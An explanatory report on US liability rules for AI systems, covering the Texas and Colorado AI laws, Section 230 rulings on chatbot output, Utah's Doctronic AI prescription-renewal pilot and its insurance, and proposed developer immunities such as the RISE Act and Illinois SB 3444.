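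Only the attorney general can enforce the act in court, though a state agency can also sanction a business it licenses after a court finds a violation. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company written notice and 60 days to fix the violation. To avoid a lawsuit, the company must fix it, document how, and change its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The money goes to the state. A consumer can report a company through the attorney general's website, but the act does not provide for compensation.

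If the case goes to court, the court starts by presuming that the company used reasonable care as the act requires. The company does not have to test its system or follow a standard to get this presumption. But the presumption gives little protection, because the main prohibitions depend on what the company intended rather than how careful it was.

The company also has a defence if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way. Finally, it can escape liability if it discovered the violation in one of four ways:

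- from feedback by a developer, deployer or another person
- through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave
- by following a state agency's guidelines
- through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework

The act names the Generative AI Profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. This framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI. The act also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks.

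This defence depends on how a company learns of a violation, so the last item is not a general safe harbour for companies that follow NIST. A company that finds a violation through testing has a defence even if it has never opened the guide, but if it first hears about the violation from the attorney general, following the guide perfectly does not help. The text does not expressly require a company to fix what it finds, though a court may be reluctant to excuse one that discovered a serious problem and ignored it.

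The act probably doesn't stop consumers from suing under other laws. Under one clause, it gives private individuals no right to sue over a breach of its own rules "or any other law", and a supplier might argue that the last phrase bars private claims about AI under any law. The more natural reading is that nobody can base a private claim on the act itself, whether directly or through another statute. If the legislature had wanted to abolish negligence claims against every AI company in Texas, it would presumably have done so more clearly.

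### Colorado's defence that nobody used

Colorado passed a more demanding law in 2024, SB 24-205. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. In return, it gave them two protections in cases brought by the attorney general.

The first was a presumption of reasonable care, which, unlike the one in Texas, a company received only if it complied with the act's detailed duties. For deployers, these included a risk management programme and impact assessments. The second was an affirmative defence for a company that discovered and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent. The Texas defence looks like a looser version of this one.

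No company ever relied on either protection, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. A large AI developer challenged the act in federal court in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice intervened in support of the challenge. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The original would have taken effect on 30 June (Dupree and Bates, 2026, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*).

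Colorado's replacement law, SB 189, removes the duty of reasonable care, so the presumption has nothing left to apply to. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) notes that it also drops the risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them, and to let them correct their data and ask for a human review.

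### Colorado's new rules on fault

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services. A chatbot that only answers questions or makes recommendations is outside the law if nobody intends or markets it for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. The travel agency's chatbot has nothing to do with these decisions, so the hotel customer would have to rely on ordinary law.

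Suppose a bank's loan-scoring system unlawfully discriminates against an applicant because of her national origin, and a court assesses her loss at $60,000. The court must divide fault between the developer and the bank according to their relative responsibility. If the bank is 70% at fault and the developer 30%, the bank owes $42,000 and the developer $18,000.

The law does not make the lender and the developer each liable for the full $60,000, except where existing law already allows that. If a small lender bore the 70% share and went bankrupt, the applicant might recover only the developer's $18,000. Dividing fault is fair between two solvent businesses, but the victim may bear the loss if one of them fails.

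The developer is not liable under this part of the law if the deployer used the system for something the developer did not intend, advertise, configure or contract for. For example, a developer might sell software that predicts who will respond to a credit card advertisement, and a bank might use it to decide who gets a loan. The loan applicant can still claim against the bank.

This is the only protection in the three states' AI laws that is clearly aimed at a claim consumers can bring themselves, but its strength is uncertain. Another section of the same law preserves all existing rights and remedies, and specifically mentions the state's anti-discrimination act. An applicant could argue that if she could have sued the developer before 2027, she still can. The developer would reply that the specific rule on intended use should override a general clause. Colorado's courts will have to decide.

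The law also voids any contract term that makes one of the two businesses indemnify the other for the other's own discriminatory acts in these decisions. A developer that sells a biased scoring system therefore cannot use the contract to pass its $18,000 share to the bank. There is an exception for a developer whose customer departed from the intended use, as long as the developer supplied the required documentation. The law expressly allows both businesses to claim on their insurance, so an insurer may cover a loss that the contract cannot shift to the other business.

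Consumers can't sue over a missing notice or a refused human review, because only the attorney general can enforce those duties. Until the end of 2029, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation if that seems possible, but doesn't have to give this time to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Texas has no such exception. Complying with the new duties is not a defence to a claim under any other law.

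### Testing programmes and new proposals

Texas also allows companies to test AI systems for up to 36 months without licences they would otherwise need. The state cannot punish a participant for breaking a rule it has waived, but it cannot waive the act's own prohibitions. A company must describe the risks its system poses to consumers when it applies, then report on the system's performance every quarter. These provisions do not expressly stop an injured customer from suing. Utah has used a similar programme for a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions.

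Some proposals would go further. The RISE Act, a federal bill, would protect developers from certain lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. In July 2026, Delaware officials unveiled a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that AI runs autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Although this would not be a safe harbour in the usual sense, if such a firm had limited liability like an ordinary company, it might have almost no assets to pay a customer's valid claim, and its owners might owe her nothing.

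### Does Section 230 cover what an AI writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from claims over what their users post. Courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a guest posts a false review on a travel site, the hotel can sue the guest but generally not the site. Unlike the state laws, Section 230 requires no testing, filing or label.

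It is less clear who provides the information when a chatbot answers a question. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls this a new battleground over liability for generative AI. If the supplier provides the information, Section 230 offers no protection, because suppliers are responsible for their own speech.

Suppliers have two main arguments that a chatbot's output comes from somebody else. The first is that a chatbot only rearranges what other people have written, much as a search engine displays extracts from their websites. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, published a reply that this "remix" argument should fail when the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist until the chatbot produced it. By that test, the argument would fail for Air Canada's chatbot if, as seems likely, nobody had ever published the refund rule it gave Moffatt.

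The other argument is that the user creates the answer by writing the prompt. This is more persuasive when a user asks for a false story about a neighbour than when a traveller asks whether she can cancel a room. Even in the first case, the user and the supplier could both be content providers, because the statute's definition covers anyone responsible for creating the information "in whole or in part".

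Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks the law does not protect the company behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, according to Reason. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 hearing, GZERO Media reported. Neither view binds a court. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that year to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it did not pass.

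AI companies have not always invoked Section 230. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had raised several other defences in a lawsuit over its chatbot, and took the omission as a sign that a Section 230 defence was probably not valid. That inference is a little too strong, since a company may have tactical reasons for preferring another argument. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that OpenAI won *Walters* on ordinary principles of fault and damages.

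### The rulings of 2026

The most relevant ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which people who had bought Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which uses AI to generate new text and images from an advertiser's message.

On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the false claims without the scammers' "inspiration", but considered the resulting language Meta's creation. He took the allegations as true, as the court did in *Garcia*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call his conclusion unprecedented among courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states.

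On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in advertisements to fake their endorsement of investments. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had helped write them. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had created the false content.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of *Bouck*, in which Section 230 doesn't protect new material from a model but may still protect material that the model copies word for word from a user or another source. On that reading, the result for the hotel customer could depend on where the mistake began. The agency would have a good Section 230 argument if the hotel had wrongly described the room as refundable and the agency's chatbot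 quoted that description exactly, but a poor one if the chatbot misread a correct description.

The *Bouck* investors still lost. In June, Seeborg dismissed their claims, ruling that they were barred by a federal statute that restricts state-law suits over misleading statements in securities sales. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but that argument brought their claims under this statute. Another judge in the same district followed his reasoning in two similar cases in July. This obstacle applies only to investments and would not affect a claim about a hotel room.

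Also in July, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation case against Google. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Adams recognised that the case raised new questions about AI but held that ordinary defamation law was enough to decide whether it could go ahead, Claims Journal reports. She did not decide whether Google was liable.

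These are early rulings by trial judges, and a higher court could disagree. But according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), a July article by two of the firm's lawyers also found that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI when defendants ask for dismissal.

Suppliers of AI agents have an even weaker argument for protection. If a woman sets a $250 limit and her agent books a $310 room, her complaint is about what the agent did with her money, so her claim does not depend on treating the supplier as a publisher.

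### Immunity, or only a defence?

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less valuable even where it applies. A trial judge had refused to dismiss claims against Meta and TikTok under Section 230, and the companies wanted to appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not, because the statute provides a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. More than 3,000 lawsuits over social media could therefore continue.

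In Techdirt's *Section 230* archive, Mike Masnick argues that this change removes the law's main benefit, which was ending weak cases before they became expensive. He quotes an earlier judge's warning that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Masnick may be overstating the change, since a trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start. But if the judge refuses, the company will generally have to defend the whole case before it can appeal on this point.

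The ruling did not concern AI, but the same rule would apply to an AI company that relied on Section 230 in those federal courts. The rule matters little for a $600 claim, which would normally go to a small claims court. But a developer facing hundreds of larger lawsuits over the same wrong answer, or its insurer, could pay lawyers for years before finding out whether Section 230 protected the developer, so some developers would rather settle.

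## What happened when Utah let an insured AI renew prescriptions?

Utah also relaxes its rules for individual AI companies through regulatory mitigation agreements. A company describes what its AI system will do and how it will protect users, and the state suspends certain rules for a limited time while it monitors the results. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the programme. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, earlier agreements covered ElizaChat's mental health app for teenagers and a Dentacor tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

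The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions online for $4 each. The pilot opened to Utah residents around the start of 2026. Doctronic has regulatory relief and says it also has malpractice insurance for the AI.

### The rules Utah relaxed

The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite its title. It lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12. Utah made four main concessions:

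- Doctronic's AI may authorise a pharmacy to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription.
- The state's licensing division will not treat this as unlicensed practice, provided that Doctronic keeps to the agreement.
- A doctor whom Doctronic merely names as the prescriber, and who has no direct contact with the patient, does not risk professional discipline for that role.
- Doctronic does not have to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them, as telehealth providers normally must.

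Patients can still sue, because the agreement expressly preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms. It protects only against action by regulators, as does Utah's defence for mental health chatbots.

Doctronic promised to indemnify the AI office and the licensing division against claims arising from the pilot, but made no such promise to patients. The agreement requires the company to have enough "financial resources" to use the AI responsibly, but does not require insurance. It also does not address restitution to users, although Utah law allows these agreements to do so.

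### How the AI renews a prescription

A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label.
2. Doctronic checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database.
3. The AI asks whether the medicine is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes her to a doctor.

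The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It must refer complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and a patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor's review at any time.

Doctors check less as the pilot goes on. Under the agreement, they review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they still review every renewal, but only after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter first phase, in which doctors review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug.

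The agreement lists nine classes, so the stricter version could mean 2,250 decisions. This is a much better safeguard, because under the signed wording 250 patients with high blood pressure could use up the first phase before the AI had renewed any blood thinners.

### What is known about the insurance

Doctronic describes its cover as a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The company's patient page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, mentions medical malpractice insurance but gives no further detail. The company does not appear to have published the policy, the insurer's name, the limit, the deductible or the exclusions. It is also unclear whether the policy covers the company's doctors as well as the company itself.

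An AI cannot owe damages, so the policyholder must be a company or a person. If the policy is ordinary malpractice insurance, an injured patient has to prove malpractice or persuade the insurer to settle to be paid.

Doctronic's terms of service made the insurance policy less useful to patients. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would almost always be $200. If a court enforced the cap, a $1 million policy would have only $200 of damages to cover per claim.

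The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises a JAMA Internal Medicine article, published on 31 August, which reported that the terms denied a doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic had apparently not made all the changes when the terms were checked.

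### The 99.2% figure

When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the human clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. They therefore disagreed about the diagnosis in roughly 95 cases but about the treatment in only four. Different illnesses often need the same treatment, but the gap suggests that the test for matching plans was fairly generous.

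The larger problem is that urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. In urgent care, the clinician has to diagnose a new complaint. A renewal starts with an existing diagnosis and requires checking whether something has changed that makes the old medicine unsafe, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys. The study did not measure how well the AI notices such changes.

A high rate of agreement can also hide dangerous mistakes. Suppose a careful doctor would approve 97 of every 100 renewal requests and refuse three as unsafe. An AI that approved everything would agree with the doctor 97% of the time but miss all three unsafe requests. 500 cases are also too few to rule out rare harm. Even if none had led to serious injury, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 600 injuries per 100,000 renewals.

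### Results from the pilot

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

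Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors, which is probably the same figure. A renewal counts towards that figure if either of two doctors agreed with the AI. A patient might care more that the first doctor hesitated over 9% of the renewals.

Doctors also thought that 31% of the AI's referrals to them were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would save patients time but could also let through more unsafe renewals.

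Nonalgorithmic gives later figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they make up just over 2% of them, but the doctors may have reviewed a different number of renewals.

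None of these 13 cases is known to have injured anyone, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. In a spring update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, officials likewise said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had sent them its own analyses of cases in which the AI and its doctors disagreed, and rated those cases "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

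### The doctors' objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from news reports. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told KUER he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths" (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). He was particularly concerned about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

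The American Medical Association (AMA) objected more broadly that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". The American College of Physicians explained in a letter that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer to concerns about immediate danger, but it didn't address the board's worry about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each one.

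The May memorandum addresses the harder question of whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. The office argued that many ordinary renewals happen without one. Busy clinics often approve requests with little review of recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills based on their own records. Requiring the full record would also exclude the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no regular doctor, and missing medication is itself dangerous.

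The office accepted that these comparisons were imperfect, because recent tests matter most for the long-term conditions Doctronic handles. As a compromise, it recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve the patient's record or arrange a free video visit, both of which the patient could decline.

It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding a checklist of bleeding symptoms for blood thinners. By July, the state had removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list.

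The office's claim that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring is unconvincing, because the same memorandum calls for current test results before Doctronic releases certain blood thinners. A JAMA Internal Medicine paper quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system could see laboratory results. The paper says, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

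### Where the pilot stands

The original 12-month agreement ended on 24 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement. Doctors were still approving every renewal seven months into the pilot, so Fortune (2026) was premature in reporting in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". Doctronic tells patients on its page that a doctor need not approve each renewal, but this describes the later phases.

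Some of the criticism has had an effect. There were initially no plans for an independent evaluation, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's data for the state, and the AI office has set up a working group with the medical board.

Utah is allowing AI to do more. A second company, Legion Health, can renew some psychiatric medicines under an agreement that also preserves patients' legal remedies. In October, the state authorised an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026)). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that most drugs in the Doctronic pilot were low risk, but warned about this kind of expansion.

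The federal position is unresolved. The Food and Drug Administration told the Associated Press in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### Following a wrong renewal

Suppose a 60-year-old man takes apixaban, a blood thinner. He tells Doctronic's AI that his stools have turned black, a warning sign of internal bleeding, but it renews the prescription for 90 days. Two weeks later, he is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. His health insurance pays for treatment, but he still has a claim worth $40,000 for lost wages, other costs and pain.

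In the first phase, he can sue both Doctronic and the doctor who approved the renewal. The agreement probably does not protect that doctor from professional discipline either, because she reviewed the case herself and was not just the named prescriber. In the final phase, there may be only a named prescriber who never saw his answers, and he would find it harder to prove that she was personally careless. The pharmacist would know that an AI had issued the renewal, but not that the man had reported black stools.

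The doctor's liability depends on ordinary malpractice law, under which the patient has to show that a reasonably careful doctor would not have approved the renewal. The standard for the company is less clear. Mello told Marketplace that the courts "have not worked that out", mostly because no one has brought a case that raises the question.

A court could hold Doctronic to the standard of a careful doctor, ask whether it developed and tested its software carefully, or treat the AI as a defective product. The first approach would suit the man best, since a medical expert could easily testify that black stools call for an examination, not a refill. The May memorandum supports him, because the office considers that Doctronic is exercising the kind of clinical judgement that "gives rise to malpractice exposure", but a court would not have to agree.

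That standard would help him less if the AI had missed something subtler. Suppose he had no symptoms, but a recent blood test showed his kidneys were failing. Doctronic could cite the office's view that clinics often renew prescriptions without checking recent tests. He could reply that the same memorandum called for current test results before an apixaban renewal.

He also has to prove that the renewal caused his injury. If he still had three weeks of pills at home, Doctronic could argue that he would have taken them and bled anyway. He could answer that a doctor would have told him to stop. To prove what he told the AI, he would need Doctronic's logs, which the company promised to keep even though it does not have to give him a medical record. Arbitration could make the logs harder to get.

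The table shows who pays if he claims only against Doctronic. It leaves out legal costs and assumes the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a limit high enough to cover the claim.

| Result | Patient loses | Doctronic loses | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He proves malpractice, and the policy covers it | $0 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| He proves malpractice, but the $200 cap applies | $39,800 | $200 | $0 |
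| He proves malpractice, but the policy excludes the error | $0, if Doctronic can pay | $40,000 | $0 |
| He cannot prove malpractice | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

A court might well refuse to enforce a $200 cap on a serious injury claim, especially after the state's own AI office objected to it. But if the arbitration clause is valid, an arbitrator would probably make that decision. While doctors approve each renewal, the patient may also be able to recover money from the reviewing doctor and her malpractice insurer. Once doctors stop approving each renewal, he will depend much more on Doctronic's assets and an insurance policy whose terms he cannot read.

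## Should developers be immune if they disclose enough?

Doctronic's patients kept their right to sue when Utah relaxed its rules, but a federal bill would take that right away from some people whose doctor, lawyer or other adviser relied on AI. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would make a developer immune from lawsuits over its AI system's mistakes if the developer had published enough about the system and a licensed professional was using it to serve a client.

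Congress has not passed the bill, although its text gives a start date of 1 December 2025. Legislators in Illinois and California have considered similar proposals to give developers legal protection in return for openness or an outside check.

### What the RISE Act would cover

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) defines an error in two ways:

- The AI product's output, action, recommendation or important omission is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm.
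- The product fails to do something that it expressly or implicitly presents itself as able to do.

In ordinary negligence law, a developer is liable only for harm it should have foreseen. The bill's first definition makes foreseeable harm part of what counts as an error, so the immunity oddly covers the mistakes for which a developer would otherwise be most likely to owe damages. A mistake that nobody could have foreseen might fall outside the immunity, but the victim would struggle to prove negligence anyway.

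The professional must hold a licence or similar authorisation, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgement when using the tool. Doctors, lawyers and engineers would normally qualify. The tool does not have to be a specialist product, so the immunity could cover the developer of a general-purpose chatbot when a doctor types a question into it.

The bill also counts a company as a developer if it sells someone else's model under its own brand. A hospital group that put its name on a licensed model could therefore claim immunity for the model's errors, though it would presumably still be liable for its doctors' carelessness.

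### What the developer must disclose

To qualify, a developer has to provide three things:

1. A public model card, which describes the sources of the training data, the testing methods and results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards.
2. A public model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include any hidden prompt, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers.
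3. Clear documentation for professionals on the product's known limitations, how it fails, and what it is suitable for.

The developer must publish the first two before it deploys the product. It may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The requirement for the model card is weaker. The card only has to follow industry standards and be as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so if every developer publishes very little, they can all comply. The bill also sets no minimum accuracy, so a tool that is wrong a third of the time could qualify if its developer discloses the error rate.

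The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a serious new type of failure. If it discovers on 1 March that its tool miscalculates doses for people with weak kidneys, it has until 31 March to tell doctors. If the error injures a patient on 20 March, the developer is still immune, unless leaving the tool in use was reckless.

If the developer misses the deadline and the error injures another patient on 10 April, the developer loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the injury. The patient would have to show that her doctor would have read the update and acted on it. That is difficult if the doctor never opened the earlier updates.

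Reckless or wilful misconduct also ends the immunity, and the bill preserves state-law claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer that knew its tool invented doses and lied about it could not remain immune. Carelessness alone does not end the immunity, so a developer could remain immune even if it skipped a test that any competent rival would have run.

### Following a false answer to a doctor

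Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool whether an antibiotic is safe to combine with her patient's heart medicine. The tool wrongly answers yes, and the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm. The patient's damages for medical bills, lost wages and pain total $300,000. A jury would hold the developer 60% responsible, because it tested the tool badly, and the doctor 40% responsible, because she should have checked.

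The table assumes that the doctor's malpractice policy has no deductible and a high enough limit. In the first row, each side pays its own share.

| Situation | Patient loses | Doctor loses | Malpractice insurer loses | Developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No immunity | $0 | $0 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Immunity, and the doctor owes only her share | $180,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Immunity, and the doctor owes everything | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |
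| The same, but the doctor's policy excludes AI | $0, if the doctor can pay | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Immunity, and the doctor was not careless | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

State law determines whether the second or the third row applies. Some states let a jury assign part of the blame to a party the victim cannot sue, so nobody pays that share of the damages. Others can make one careless defendant pay for the whole injury.

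In the third row, the insurer would normally try to recover $180,000 from the developer. The immunity blocks this too, because the bill overrides state-law claims against the developer over the error, whoever brings them. Malpractice premiums could then rise for doctors who use AI. A developer that had agreed by contract to reimburse a hospital for errors might also argue that the bill cancels that promise, since a lawsuit to enforce it is arguably a state-law claim over an error.

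The patient is worst off in the last row. A doctor is not careless if other careful doctors would also have trusted the tool, and careful doctors will trust these tools more often as they improve. Without the immunity, the patient could at least try to prove that the developer was careless or the product defective. Many states also cap damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, so a patient who can sue only her doctor may receive less even if she wins.

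### People who ask the chatbot themselves

The immunity does not apply if the patient puts the same question to the same chatbot at home, because no professional is using it to serve a client. She can sue the developer under ordinary law, subject to the warnings and caps in its terms. The immunity also does not cover the hotel customer's claim, because a travel agency's chatbot is not used by a learned professional exercising independent judgement. PYMNTS contrasts this limit with a broader proposal of the time, a moratorium on state AI rules.

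The developer would therefore be liable for a careless answer to a patient but immune for the same answer to her doctor. This makes some sense because the doctor should be able to spot mistakes and usually has insurance, but it works badly for mistakes that even a careful doctor would miss.

In Doctronic's pilot, the immunity would depend on how closely doctors were involved. While a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, the company could argue that a professional is using its tool. Once the AI approves most renewals alone, that argument mostly fails. The bill would give such companies a reason to keep doctors involved, but also to have them approve renewals as quickly as possible.

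### Illinois's bill on catastrophes

In February 2026, Illinois senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, which would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for much larger disasters. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly.

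A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve either somebody using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Almost no consumer mistake would meet both tests. If a chatbot gave two million travellers the wrong refund rule and each lost $600, their losses would total $1.2 billion, but an honest mistake about a refund involves neither a weapon nor a crime. The closest case might be an AI that renewed prescriptions by itself and killed 100 patients, because recklessly causing a death can be a crime.

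The threshold would have had a perverse effect for disasters that qualified. Victims could have sued a careless developer if an attack injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100.

In exchange for immunity, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the results. It could skip these steps if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol also complied automatically if it accepted certain EU safety requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models.

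*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticised the bill. Anat Lior said it set the bar "very low", because companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic also opposed the bill.

OpenAI had backed SB 3444, but in May it told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did not support the bill's liability safe harbour, and that some people had mistaken its silence on that provision for an endorsement (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). The statement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier position, because the safe harbour was the bill's main purpose and a company spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in April.

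The bill never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The X Radio reports that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. The law therefore does not give consumers a new way to sue.

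### Trading protection for a certificate

Disclosure relies on developers to report on themselves, whereas California's SB 813 originally offered legal protection in exchange for an outside check. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the protection as civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI, while Pillsbury, a law firm, describes it as an affirmative defence against certain claims.

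Legislators soon weakened the bill. By May 2025, certification would have created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill then stalled, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the group behind the idea, planned to propose a different type of legal protection.

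The bill became law on 9 September 2026, according to the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026). A state agency must take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. The legislature's summary of the law, as published by CalMatters, describes working groups and annual reports but no protection from lawsuits. The bill had offered certified developers immunity 18 months earlier, but the law gives them little beyond certification.

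Other states have been cautious too. In April 2026, Virginia ordered a study of independent verification, and Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes both. A draft bill in Ohio would still give a legal benefit, a rebuttable presumption, to developers who complete the verification process. Citizen Portal reports that a supporter compared the idea to Underwriters Laboratories and expected schools and healthcare buyers to be early users.

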